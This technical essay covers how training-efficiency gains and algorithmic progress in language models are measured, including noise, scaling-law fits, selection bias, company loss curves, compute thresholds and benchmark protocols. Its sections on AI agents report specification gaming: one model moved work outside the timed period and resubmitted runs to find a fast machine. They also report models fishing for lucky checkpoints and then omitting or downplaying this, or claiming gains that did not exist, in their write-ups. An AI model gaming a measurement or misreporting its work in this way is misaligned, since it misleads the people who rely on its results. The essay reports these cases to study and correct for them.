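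Removing one component at a time therefore can't correctly divide the credit among them. In the warmup example, removing either fix while keeping the other makes no difference, so neither appears to help. A paper with four changes can test all 16 combinations at a small scale. Twenty changes have over a million combinations, too many to test, so the reliable figure is the speedup of the whole stack.

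For example, gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that an AI agent in Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project found about 20 changes to a small model's training in two days. Together they cut the time to train a larger model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a speedup of 1.12. If the changes contributed equally, each gave about 0.6%. Detecting one such gain on the 520-million-parameter model would take about 170 pairs of runs if the noise were 0.003 nats. The claim that the changes were additive is therefore much harder to support than the total speedup.

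### AI agents and fast selection

According to Fortune (2026), some critics of autoresearch objected that automated searches for better training settings have existed for years. Agents can now also write code, read results and run thousands of experiments, so even a small amount of noise gives them many chances to find a false gain. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure noticed that the last "kept improvement" in a plot from autoresearch was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.

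Repeated runs can select for a fast machine as well as a lucky seed. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum asked models to shorten the training of a small image classifier, for which the best contest time was 1.98 seconds. Fable 5's measured improvement was 22%, but part of this came from moving work outside the timed period and submitting repeatedly in search of a fast machine. After an audit and 200 reruns, a real gain of 7.6% remained. It came mainly from starting with smaller images, a technique used in other image-training contests but not by earlier entrants in this one.

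Good agents can also handle noise well. Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the NanoGPT speedrun, for a total of 153 runs, and gave them a slightly too large estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. The stronger agents repeated borderline experiments with three seeds and used eight only when a gain looked likely.

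Fable 5 cut the step count from a baseline of 3,290 to 2,726, the closest any model came to the human record of 2,600. Selection also affects the ranking of models. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising after about 24 hours, when two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps. Picking the best of three at that point lowers a model's step count by about 40, which is more than the 10 steps that separated Opus 5 and Kimi K3 at the finish.

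#### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, is used after pretraining and teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on this method, each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong baseline and no internet access.

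GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% at equal wall-clock time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model's output claimed one.

Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances at a good score. Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both models knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the purpose was "to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them briefly, for only some of the measures, so a reader who had only the write-ups could not have corrected for the number of attempts. Both write-ups also described mechanisms as new inventions although they did little.

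Newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its training data probably included the human paper, and it built on a partial reimplementation of that paper's method. The test covers only one method, so the 15% figure does not measure what agents can contribute in general. The result is good evidence that a gain reported by an agent needs to be checked with an independent rerun.

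#### What the speedrun's records leave out

METR's April 2026 note on the NanoGPT speedrun compares human and agent contributions. Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent, always alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate ideas, though one agent found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug people had missed for months. Recent human records were often no deeper, and shallow and moderate ideas together account for about 21 of the 31-fold speedup. METR doesn't conclude that agents have worse ideas, because there are only four cases and the rating is subjective.

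The records contain only ideas that worked, which creates survivorship bias. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts the agents needed, how much compute they used or how closely people directed them. The records also omit most of the human effort. The Decoder reports a METR estimate of about 16 hours of human work per 1% speedup, and contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. Comparing an agent's successes alone with that total would make the agent look much too efficient.

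A separate problem is that an agent may have seen the speedrun's code, or papers with the same ideas, during its own training. Fulcrum found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had memorised one complete former record in the image contest and that Fable 5 had memorised a later one. METR suggests starting an agent from the latest record, so that it gets no credit for repeating older ones, but an idea remembered from a paper would still count as a discovery. The source of an idea matters for predicting whether the agent will keep finding improvements once the published ideas run out, though not to someone who only wants a faster training run.

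## Estimating progress across years and companies

A controlled comparison measures the speedup from one method, but forecasters and regulators usually want to know how much less compute the whole field needs each year to reach the same performance. Nobody can retrain every important model of the past decade, so researchers mostly estimate this rate of algorithmic progress from results that other teams have already published. The estimates discussed below range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold per year.

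### A scaling law with the year in it

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers. They had the test loss, publication date, parameter count and number of training tokens needed for the analysis for 231 of these models. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the losses were measured on three old test collections, two of them made from Wikipedia articles.

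The team then fitted a scaling law in which efficiency grows with Y, the number of years since a reference date:

L = A/(N × e^(nY))^α + B/(D × e^(dY))^β

If one model is published a year later than another, the law treats the later model as if it had e^n times its actual number of parameters and e^d times its actual number of tokens. Most versions of the law omit the loss floor because these data give a poor estimate of it.

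The published coefficients imply n = 0.06 and d = 0.90. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add up to 0.96, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^0.96 = 2.6 a year, or by half every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months over many fits to resampled data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

That interval is wide enough to allow any gain from 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. Pooling the ten versions of the law that best predicted held-out models gives a median of 7.8 months and an interval of 1.5 to 17.6, or gains of 1.6 to 256 times a year. The split between n and d is even less certain. Neither rate differs significantly from zero by itself, because a fit with a higher n and a lower d predicts the losses about as well.

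As a check, the team looked for later models that reached an older model's loss with less compute. The compute required halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's loss, every 6.9 months for Gopher's and every 14.9 months for that of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model.

The study is best known for a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, an extrapolation that starts in 2014 because the earliest model with a known compute budget dates from that year. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Compounding also magnifies small differences in the rate. Nine years at a halving time of 8.4 months gives a factor of 7,400, and the ends of the 95% interval give 190 and 17 million.

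### Which errors carry over

An error that raises losses by the same proportion every year cancels out of a yearly rate of progress, but if the error shrinks over the years it looks like progress, and if it grows it hides progress.

Random differences between seeds mostly average out across about 200 models. Poor tuning and unfinished learning-rate decay affect the estimate only if they became rarer over the years, in which case better practice is counted as better algorithms. Better practice does reduce the compute developers need, but they can make that improvement only once. A poor split of compute between model size and training text should distort the estimate less than it would a single comparison, because the scaling law has a separate term for each.

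Test conditions changed over the period. Newer models use longer contexts, which lowers their measured loss. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this effect was 10% to 60% as large each year as that of algorithmic progress. Later models trained on web text may also have been trained on some of the Wikipedia articles in the tests. Ho and colleagues argue that changes in testing are too small to explain the whole trend, since a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. They can't separate the effect of better training text from that of better use of the same text, so their rate includes both.

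The hardest problem is that training runs grew larger while algorithms improved. Estimates of how much of each year's improvement came from size can therefore be systematically biased.

### Whitfill's selection bias

In an experiment, the researcher decides which method gets which budget. In published data the developers decided, and they had probably already tested their algorithms in smaller runs. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the estimated rate:

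1. Developers in the same year have algorithms of different quality, but the fitted law gives every model from that year the same efficiency.
2. Suppose that developers with better algorithms also use more text. Models with more text then have lower losses for two reasons. The fit credits both to the text, so its exponent β is too high.
3. If β is too high, the growth of datasets seems to explain more of the improvement over the years. Less is left for algorithms, and the estimated rate of progress is too low.
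4. If developers with better algorithms use less text, β is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

In a simplified example, the scaling law includes only the amount of text and has no loss floor. Every year, one developer uses ten times as much text as another. Both double their text and their data efficiency annually, so the true rate of progress is a factor of 2 a year. If the larger developer's algorithms are also twice as efficient as its rival's, its lower loss reflects a 20-fold advantage, but the fit accounts only for the tenfold difference in text. It therefore overestimates β by 30% and gives a rate of progress of 1.45 a year. If the larger developer's algorithms are half as efficient, the fit underestimates β by 30% and gives a rate of 3.6 a year.

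The direction of the error depends on whether dataset size and algorithm quality are positively or negatively correlated across companies, and nobody knows which. Whitfill gives a plausible reason for each. A company with very large datasets often also has skilled engineers who improve its algorithms, but a company whose algorithms already put it in the lead has less reason to pay for more text.

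To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses with a known rate of progress, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each strength of correlation. The true rate was 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, which means a gain of e^0.45, or 1.57 times, per year.

| Correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size | Estimated rate | Gain per year | Halving time |
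|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 1.18 | 4.2 years |
| None | 0.45 (the true rate) | 1.57 | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 2.53 | 9 months |

If the compute needed to reach a given performance actually halved every 18 months, the estimated halving time could still be nine months, close to the estimate Ho and colleagues published. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on an assumption about how much algorithm quality varies within a year.

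Whitfill also gives a rough estimate of the bias. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives 0.04. The rate of progress is a yearly coefficient divided by β, so a β that is nine times too low could make the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

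The same simplified law shows that selection can't explain most of the gap between the exponents. Selection changes how a fit divides the yearly fall in loss between text and algorithms, but it doesn't change the total fall. That total is proportional to β times the sum of the growth rates of dataset size and algorithmic efficiency. The simulated results imply that datasets grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.95, or 2.6-fold a year. With the coefficients from Ho and colleagues, the yearly fall is 0.040 × (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.074. If β were 0.37, the same fall would require the two rates to sum to only 0.20. Since text alone contributes 0.95, algorithms would have had to lose about half their efficiency every year.

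The range of the data is a more likely cause. Ho and colleagues note that about 80% of their models with known compute used roughly 4 × 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP, a range in which steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike. The ninefold correction therefore isn't usable, but the selection problem remains, and its size and direction are unknown. Whitfill suggests that researchers either run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or find events that changed developers' compute without affecting their algorithms, as a late delivery of chips might.

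### A direct measurement from the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun largely avoids this problem because contestants train models of about the same size to the same loss on the same text. In 2026 Gundlach used its records to measure progress directly, with AI models estimating the FLOPs behind each record. Compute fell almost as fast as training time. Software improvements that save time without reducing the amount of arithmetic sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1.

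The total gain was about 30-fold by early 2026, or 1.6 times a year at fixed data and model size over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. Contestants needed less than two years, but they drew largely on ideas published since 2019, so spreading the gain over all seven years is a reasonable way to measure the field's progress. The result depends on the last record included. The 39.9-second record of September 2026 is 68 times as fast as the original run, which would be 1.8 times a year over the same seven years if compute fell as much as time did.

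The earlier experiments with LSTMs and transformers imply almost the same rate as the speedrun, a factor of 1.58 per year from 2012 to 2023, for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the speedrun's rate implies a 6.8-fold total gain and the experiments only a 2.9-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun techniques work only at small scale, and that the experiments missed some innovations.

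### Why the estimates differ

Data explains part of the difference between the speedrun's rate of 1.6 times a year and the 2.7 times a year implied by the 8.4-month halving time. Gundlach estimates, very roughly, that better text and better use of text since GPT-2 add another factor of ten, which raises the speedrun's rate to about 2.2 times a year. This estimate is based largely on HellaSwag scores, so it may not apply to loss. Patel and Han also found that data produced large gains on benchmarks.

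Scale explains another part of the estimated progress, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. A fit like that of Ho and colleagues therefore shows progress even when developers only train with more compute. In an example from the February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the advantage grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025, which would add 39% a year to the estimate. This probably happened to some extent, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers.

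The essay estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This is a quick estimate by someone with no experience of training language models, but it is consistent with the modest gains that controlled comparisons usually find.

At the high end, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. The essay suggests that this figure may involve double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its hardware utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers can call that a 1.5-fold compute multiplier. But anyone who multiplies it by the growth in the number of chips counts the same improvement twice, because utilisation has only returned to its original level.

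*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, including gains from post-training. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average is 60-fold.

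Several errors from earlier sections probably inflate these two figures. Compute estimates for commercial models are uncertain, and picking the model with the lowest estimate tends to favor underestimates. Newer models have also had more training on benchmark-style questions, and a small model may have learned from a larger one whose compute the comparison leaves out. The post forecasts an efficiency gain of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

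| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | about 1.3 | The core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
| Gundlach's speedrun measurement | 1.6 | Small models at fixed data and size, 2019 to 2026 |
| The same, with a rough allowance for data | 2.2 | Also includes better text and better use of it |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | Pretraining loss in published models, 2012 to 2023 |
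| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16 to 60 | Matching existing benchmark scores, including later training, 2023 to 2025 |

### OpenAI's loss record

All these estimates rely on published models or small experiments. The OpenAI losses mentioned in the first section are a rare series from inside a leading company. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published them in November 2026. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase.

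Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the series and estimated from the data where they meet. The lines meet in February 2026, and loss fell 7.1 times as fast after that point as before. They left out a newer internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, METR has since widened the figure to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

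Before the break, loss fell by only 0.022 nats a year, so a small error in that figure changes the ratio a lot. If the true figure were 0.03, the ratio would be 5.2 instead of 7.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer's tokens cover more text, each is harder to predict, and the later models' losses would look too high next to GPT-4's. That would hide some early progress and exaggerate the break.

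The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it contains only code. A company that adds more code to its training text will lower its loss on the test set faster than its loss on other text. If AI models wrote some of the held-out code, later models trained on similar output may also predict it more accurately.

#### Why the record doesn't measure efficiency

Calculating a speedup requires knowing the training compute, even if the loss is measured perfectly. At 0.156 nats a year, loss falls by about 0.1 nats in eight months. Suppose it falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the compute exponent is 0.178, as in the refitted Chinchilla law. With a loss floor of 0.5, the old recipe would need five times the compute to reach 0.8. The factor would be 2.8 with a floor of 0.3 and 49 with a floor of 0.7. Whatever the factor, better algorithms, more compute or a mix of the two could account for it. Nobody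 outside the company knows the floor for this code, or the exponent.

Cotra and Denain discuss what other data would help interpret the trend. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. That would separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, but an outsider would also need parameter and token counts, because a deliberately overtrained model has a higher loss than its compute could have achieved. A few runs of an old recipe with more compute would help even more, because they would show directly how much of the fall in loss came from compute.

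#### A backlog instead of a new trend

The two straight lines suggest a speedup that began in early 2026 and will continue. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then finished a model codenamed Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research producing results all at once. The company could then apply its accumulated ideas and unused compute together in a few progressively larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for such a run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

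gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". It fits the flat period as well as the steep one, which is a point in its favour. If it is right, the average over the whole record is a better guide than either slope. That average is roughly 0.05 nats a year, about twice the early rate and a third of the recent one. The graph can't rule out a lasting acceleration, partly because AI may have helped with the research. More models would help to decide between them, since a backlog eventually runs out.

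Techkoll reports that two broader capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching change in trend. In a preliminary note, METR researchers offer a possible explanation. Models may also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and this could raise benchmark results while pretraining loss hardly changes.

### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Anthropic's loss had kept falling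 before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect that difference if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic didn't, but it isn't proof.

Kaplan's main caution is that pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal gives the figures he used, which are scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a pretraining loss of about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses score 130, 133 and 140. A rate of progress based on pretraining loss would include almost none of these gains, while the catch-up estimate includes all of them.

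### Use in forecasts and compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models with that capability over time. The table shows how quickly this happens for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today.

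| Gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 2.7 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,000 after three years, so the result depends mainly on which estimate is used. The speedrun figure is suitable for forecasting progress in small models trained on fixed text. For large models it is probably too low, because it leaves out gains from better data and from methods that help mainly at scale.

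The figure of 2.7 from Ho and colleagues is a reasonable long-run average for pretraining, as long as the forecast includes its wide interval. Using it also assumes that compute keeps growing. If part of the measured progress came from running transformers at increasing scale, that part would disappear once compute stopped growing. A forecaster who models a slowdown in chip supply therefore can't hold the figure constant.

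The catch-up rate is the right measure for a threshold meant to cover a given level of ability, since regulators care about what a finished model can do. It supports the claim that a fixed threshold can become outdated within a year or two, but not a particular schedule for lowering it. It measures how fast followers reach an existing level, so it is weak evidence of how fast the leading models improve.

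According to Faisal, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A rule that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would not have covered them, whatever the yearly gain in training efficiency.

Pachocki proposes limits based partly on loss instead, which would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms. But a limit set just below 0.9 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's further objections: companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would combine shared loss data with a capability score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring,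 and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A loss limit for several companies would also need a common test text and a common unit, such as bits per byte, which the two published curves don't share.

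## A comparison protocol, applied to one published claim

Two public benchmarks already enforce many of the precautions from earlier sections. AlgoPerf fixes nearly everything in advance, including how much tuning each entrant may do. Track 3 of the NanoGPT speedrun fixes the model and data, but lets anyone improve the baseline.

### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a set quality on several tasks. Its first competition had eight base workloads, each a fixed combination of dataset, model and target score. They covered ad clicks, MRI scans, molecules and translation, with two models each for image and speech recognition. The organizers set the targets at levels that standard optimizers could reach after heavy tuning, and timed every run on the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs.

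Entrants chose between two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, the organisers drew five hyperparameter settings per workload from a range the entrant had specified, and only the fastest counted. Under self-tuning, there were no settings to choose. The algorithm was allowed to run three times as long, but any tuning it did counted towards its time.

The score comes from a performance profile, which gives the share of workloads a submission finishes within various multiples of the best time, such as 1.25 or 2. It rewards being close to the best time on many workloads more than being fastest on a few. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the results, reports that a version of Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimizer, won the external ruleset although it was fastest on only two of the eight base workloads. On translation it took more than twice as long as the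 fastest entry. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate decay, won the self-tuning ruleset and was fastest on four. Only one submission could reliably train the ResNet image model within its budget.

*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) compared Schedule-Free AdamW with other methods that need no learning-rate tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW reached seven of eight targets, while none of the others reached more than five. Its times came from the competition, because no version in JAX, the software library used for the other methods, could reproduce them.

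The October 2026 results in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* suggest that this matters. A new version of Schedule-Free AdamW again came first in self-tuning, which now has nine workloads. Its PyTorch and JAX versions reached the targets on different sets of workloads, which the paper attributes to differences in running time between the two libraries. The second-place submission used settings that made it essentially AdamW, so a well-tuned baseline beat nearly all the newer methods.

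AlgoPerf is strongest on tuning and breadth. Its workloads are small by the standards of current language models, so it provides little evidence about scale. Its scores depend on the fastest competitor on each workload and can change when another competitor enters, so they aren't speedups.

### The NanoGPT step-count track

Track 3 keeps the speedrun's target loss of 3.28 but counts steps instead of minutes. Entrants may change the optimizer and related settings such as the initial weights, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. Everything else is fixed, including the batch size of about 524,000 tokens, so nobody can lower the step count by using a larger one. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which used the track to test AI agents, notes that a method can win even if it is slow in wall-clock time.

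The baseline is part of the contest, and it has moved a long way:

| Baseline | Steps to the target |
|---|---|
| AdamW, one run | 5,625 |
| Muon, first setting, April 2026 | 3,600 |
| Muon, second setting, April 2026 | 3,500 |
| Muon, official tuned setting | 3,325 |
| Muon, retuned in mid-2026 | 3,250 |

The April entries for Muon come from *Leaderboard*, a log that copies the track's starting records, and the AdamW figure comes from the Hyperball paper by Wen and colleagues. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) traces the last entry to pull request 323 in the project's repository, which includes the logs of ten runs. The last entry used the same learning rate as the 3,500-step entry, 0.025, but four times the weight decay.

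Retuning Muon cut its step count from 3,325 to 3,250. That is a speedup of only 1.02, but many entries on the track claim gains of that size. NorMuon also took 3,250 steps in the logs that Wen and colleagues collected, so retuned Muon matches it, although someone could retune NorMuon too. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* proposes a Muon variant that takes 3,200 steps. It reports a saving of 1.5% because it used the retuned baseline, but it could have reported 3.8% against the official setting.

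The retuned baseline only just passes the track's test for luck. Its ten runs averaged 3.27866, just under the ten-run limit of 3.27874. I calculated that limit from the 3.27859 that Prime Intellect used for eight runs, since the required margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The same average would have failed with eight runs. This may be why *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tuned Muon, run with eight seeds, did not reach the target within 3,250 steps.

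An open baseline improves only if people work on it. Most entries start from Muon, and contributors have made it 1.11 times as fast as the first setting by tuning alone. AdamW's figure comes from one run. Dividing 5,625 by 3,250 gives Muon a speedup of 1.7 over AdamW, well above the 1.4 that the 2025 retest found when both were tuned. Part of the difference is probably due to contributors putting less work into AdamW.

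The track also allows runs to stop before their learning-rate decay finishes. In Prime Intellect's best agent-made entry, the schedule ended at step 3,050, but the model crossed the target loss around step 2,920 and the count stopped there. An entry's step count therefore depends partly on where the entrant puts the end of the schedule.

### The protocol

The checklist below combines the two benchmarks' rules with the findings of the earlier sections. The order matters because each choice constrains the later ones. For example, the token budget sets the schedule length, and the best learning rate depends on both, so changing an early choice requires retuning. An asterisk marks a rule or number proposed here rather than taken from an existing standard.

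| Choice | Minimum for a small group | Fuller version for a large laboratory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost unit | Report tokens, FLOPs including the optimizer's own work, and time on one named machine. Put the least favourable speedup in the abstract.* | Add filtering, teacher models, tuning and peak memory, measured on the cluster that will do the training. | Kaddour and colleagues: at a fixed 24-hour budget, no method clearly beat the baseline. |
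| 2. Size and token budget | Train both methods near 20 tokens per parameter and check half and twice the model size.* | Find each method's own optimum, then compare again at the size and training length of the planned product. | Huang and colleagues: one method lost at 12.5 tokens per parameter and gained 1.45 times at 400. |
| 3. Tuning budget | Give both methods the same number of runs, about 20, with separate ranges and no best value at the edge of a range. | Tune every setting in repeated passes. Ask someone who favours the baseline to tune it.* | Wen and colleagues: tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. |
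| 4. Finished cooldown | Compare only final losses, with both learning rates lowered to zero. | Tune the schedule separately for each method and training length. | Bergsma and colleagues: a missing cooldown raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.2 nats. |
| 5. Several scales | Use three sizes that span a factor of 100 in compute, and claim nothing beyond another factor of 100.* | Predict the speedup at a tenth of the final budget, then train the baseline there as well.* | Wen and colleagues: Muon's speedup fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew. |
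| 6. Clean test data | Train both methods on the same tokens. Report loss on several kinds of text, after removing copied passages. | Use private text from several sources and parsers, and give all models the same practice before benchmarks. | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues: shared practice removed a gap of 19 points. |
| 7. Seeds | Rerun the winner and the baseline with three new paired seeds and give the interval. | Fix the number of seeds and the rule for failed runs beforehand, and use enough pairs to detect the claimed gain. | *PowerStep*: five AdamW runs differed by up to 0.016 nats. |
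| 8. Disclosure | Publish code, logs, search ranges and the number of ideas tried. | Publish model sizes and token counts. Show an outside evaluator whatever must stay secret.* | *Purifying Shampoo*, discussed below. |

Papers need to disclose more than a method's name, as Shampoo shows. According to *Purifying Shampoo* (2025), the version that won AlgoPerf depended on several additions to the published algorithm. The most important was grafting, which rescales each layer's update to match the size of a second optimizer's update. The winning version also saved time by recalculating a slow part of the update only occasionally. In *Clarifying Shampoo*, Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found Shampoo more token-efficient than Muon in controlled tests. To check such a ranking, readers need to know which of these additions were used. Even basic facts such as model size can differ between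 papers. Hu and colleagues report 124 million parameters for the Track 3 model, while *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* reports 162 million. The difference is the size of one table of token vectors, so the two papers probably count the input and output tables differently.

Peak memory is on the list because an optimizer that saves steps may need more of it. *Navigating LLM Valley* puts ordinary AdamW training at up to 16 bytes per parameter, half of them for the optimizer's two running averages. The paper also recommends reporting communication between machines and the size of saved checkpoints.

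#### What the minimum costs

The small-group version takes less compute than many people assume. For example, a group could train models with 50, 160 and 500 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 3 × 10^17, 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^19 FLOP per run respectively. Each method could get 40 tuning runs at the smallest size, 20 at the middle size and 3 at the largest, followed by 3 runs with new seeds at the largest. Adding one longer baseline run to convert the loss gap into a speedup brings the total for both methods to 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

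An H100 that reaches 40% of its peak speed would need about 380 hours, or roughly $1,100 at $3 an hour. Small models often run less efficiently, so the actual cost could be two or three times that. With noise of 0.003 nats between seeds, three pairs are enough to detect a 1.1x speedup but not a 1.03x one.

If even this is too much, it makes sense to drop the largest size and the claim about scale but keep the tuning, because an under-tuned comparison at 500 million parameters can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. A careful result at 160 million is still useful to the next team. A single person can also do a good deal of this work. In *AdamW or Muon?*, the blogger lucaslingle shortened the Muon runs to take the same time as the AdamW runs, and compared both optimizers at the end of their learning-rate schedules.

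### Magic's claim

On September 8, 2026, Magic, a company that develops coding models, claimed to have matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer FLOPs. DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, and Base is the version before reinforcement learning. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost of the matching run at about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and had a lower loss than every open base model Magic tested.

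This gain is much larger than any found for an optimizer or an architecture in the earlier sections' controlled comparisons, apart from the long extrapolations. The claim also compares two companies' complete recipes, so the protocol can't be applied line by line, but it can still show which parts of the claim are well supported.

#### How Magic calculated the multipliers

Magic trained its current recipe at four budgets, from about 10^21 to 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, and measured loss in bits per byte on private text. It fitted a curve to the four results and found the compute at which the curve reaches an open model's loss. The multiplier is the open model's training compute, estimated as 6ND, divided by the compute found from the curve.

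On private code, DeepSeek V4 Pro has a loss of 0.202 bits per byte and took 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Magic's curve reaches the same loss at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 48 times less compute. Magic fitted the curve to its own method instead of the baseline, so it needed only one data point from each rival, but its figures don't show how DeepSeek's recipe would improve with more compute.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
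|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 29 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 24 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 62 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 26 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 16 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127 | 72 | 58 | 15 |

The headline figure of 50 is close to the results for code and for research papers as a whole. The multiplier against the same model ranges from 21 to 127, depending on the test text.

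#### What Magic did well

Magic's handling of test data is better than that of most academic papers. The test code came from Magic's own codebase and from codebases it had bought from startups, and the test papers were recent and rarely cited. Magic removed any test document that shared a 96-character stretch with its training text or overlapped too much with it in overall wording. But Magic could filter only against its own training text. If DeepSeek's training text contained some of the test papers, that would have lowered DeepSeek's loss and made the multiplier too small.

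Magic also extracted the test text with a different parser from the one it used for training, so that its model would not benefit from familiar formatting. It ran the open models in two inference programs on two types of hardware, found faults in some combinations, and asked another company, Fireworks, to confirm the results. Such faults would have raised the open models' losses and inflated every multiplier.

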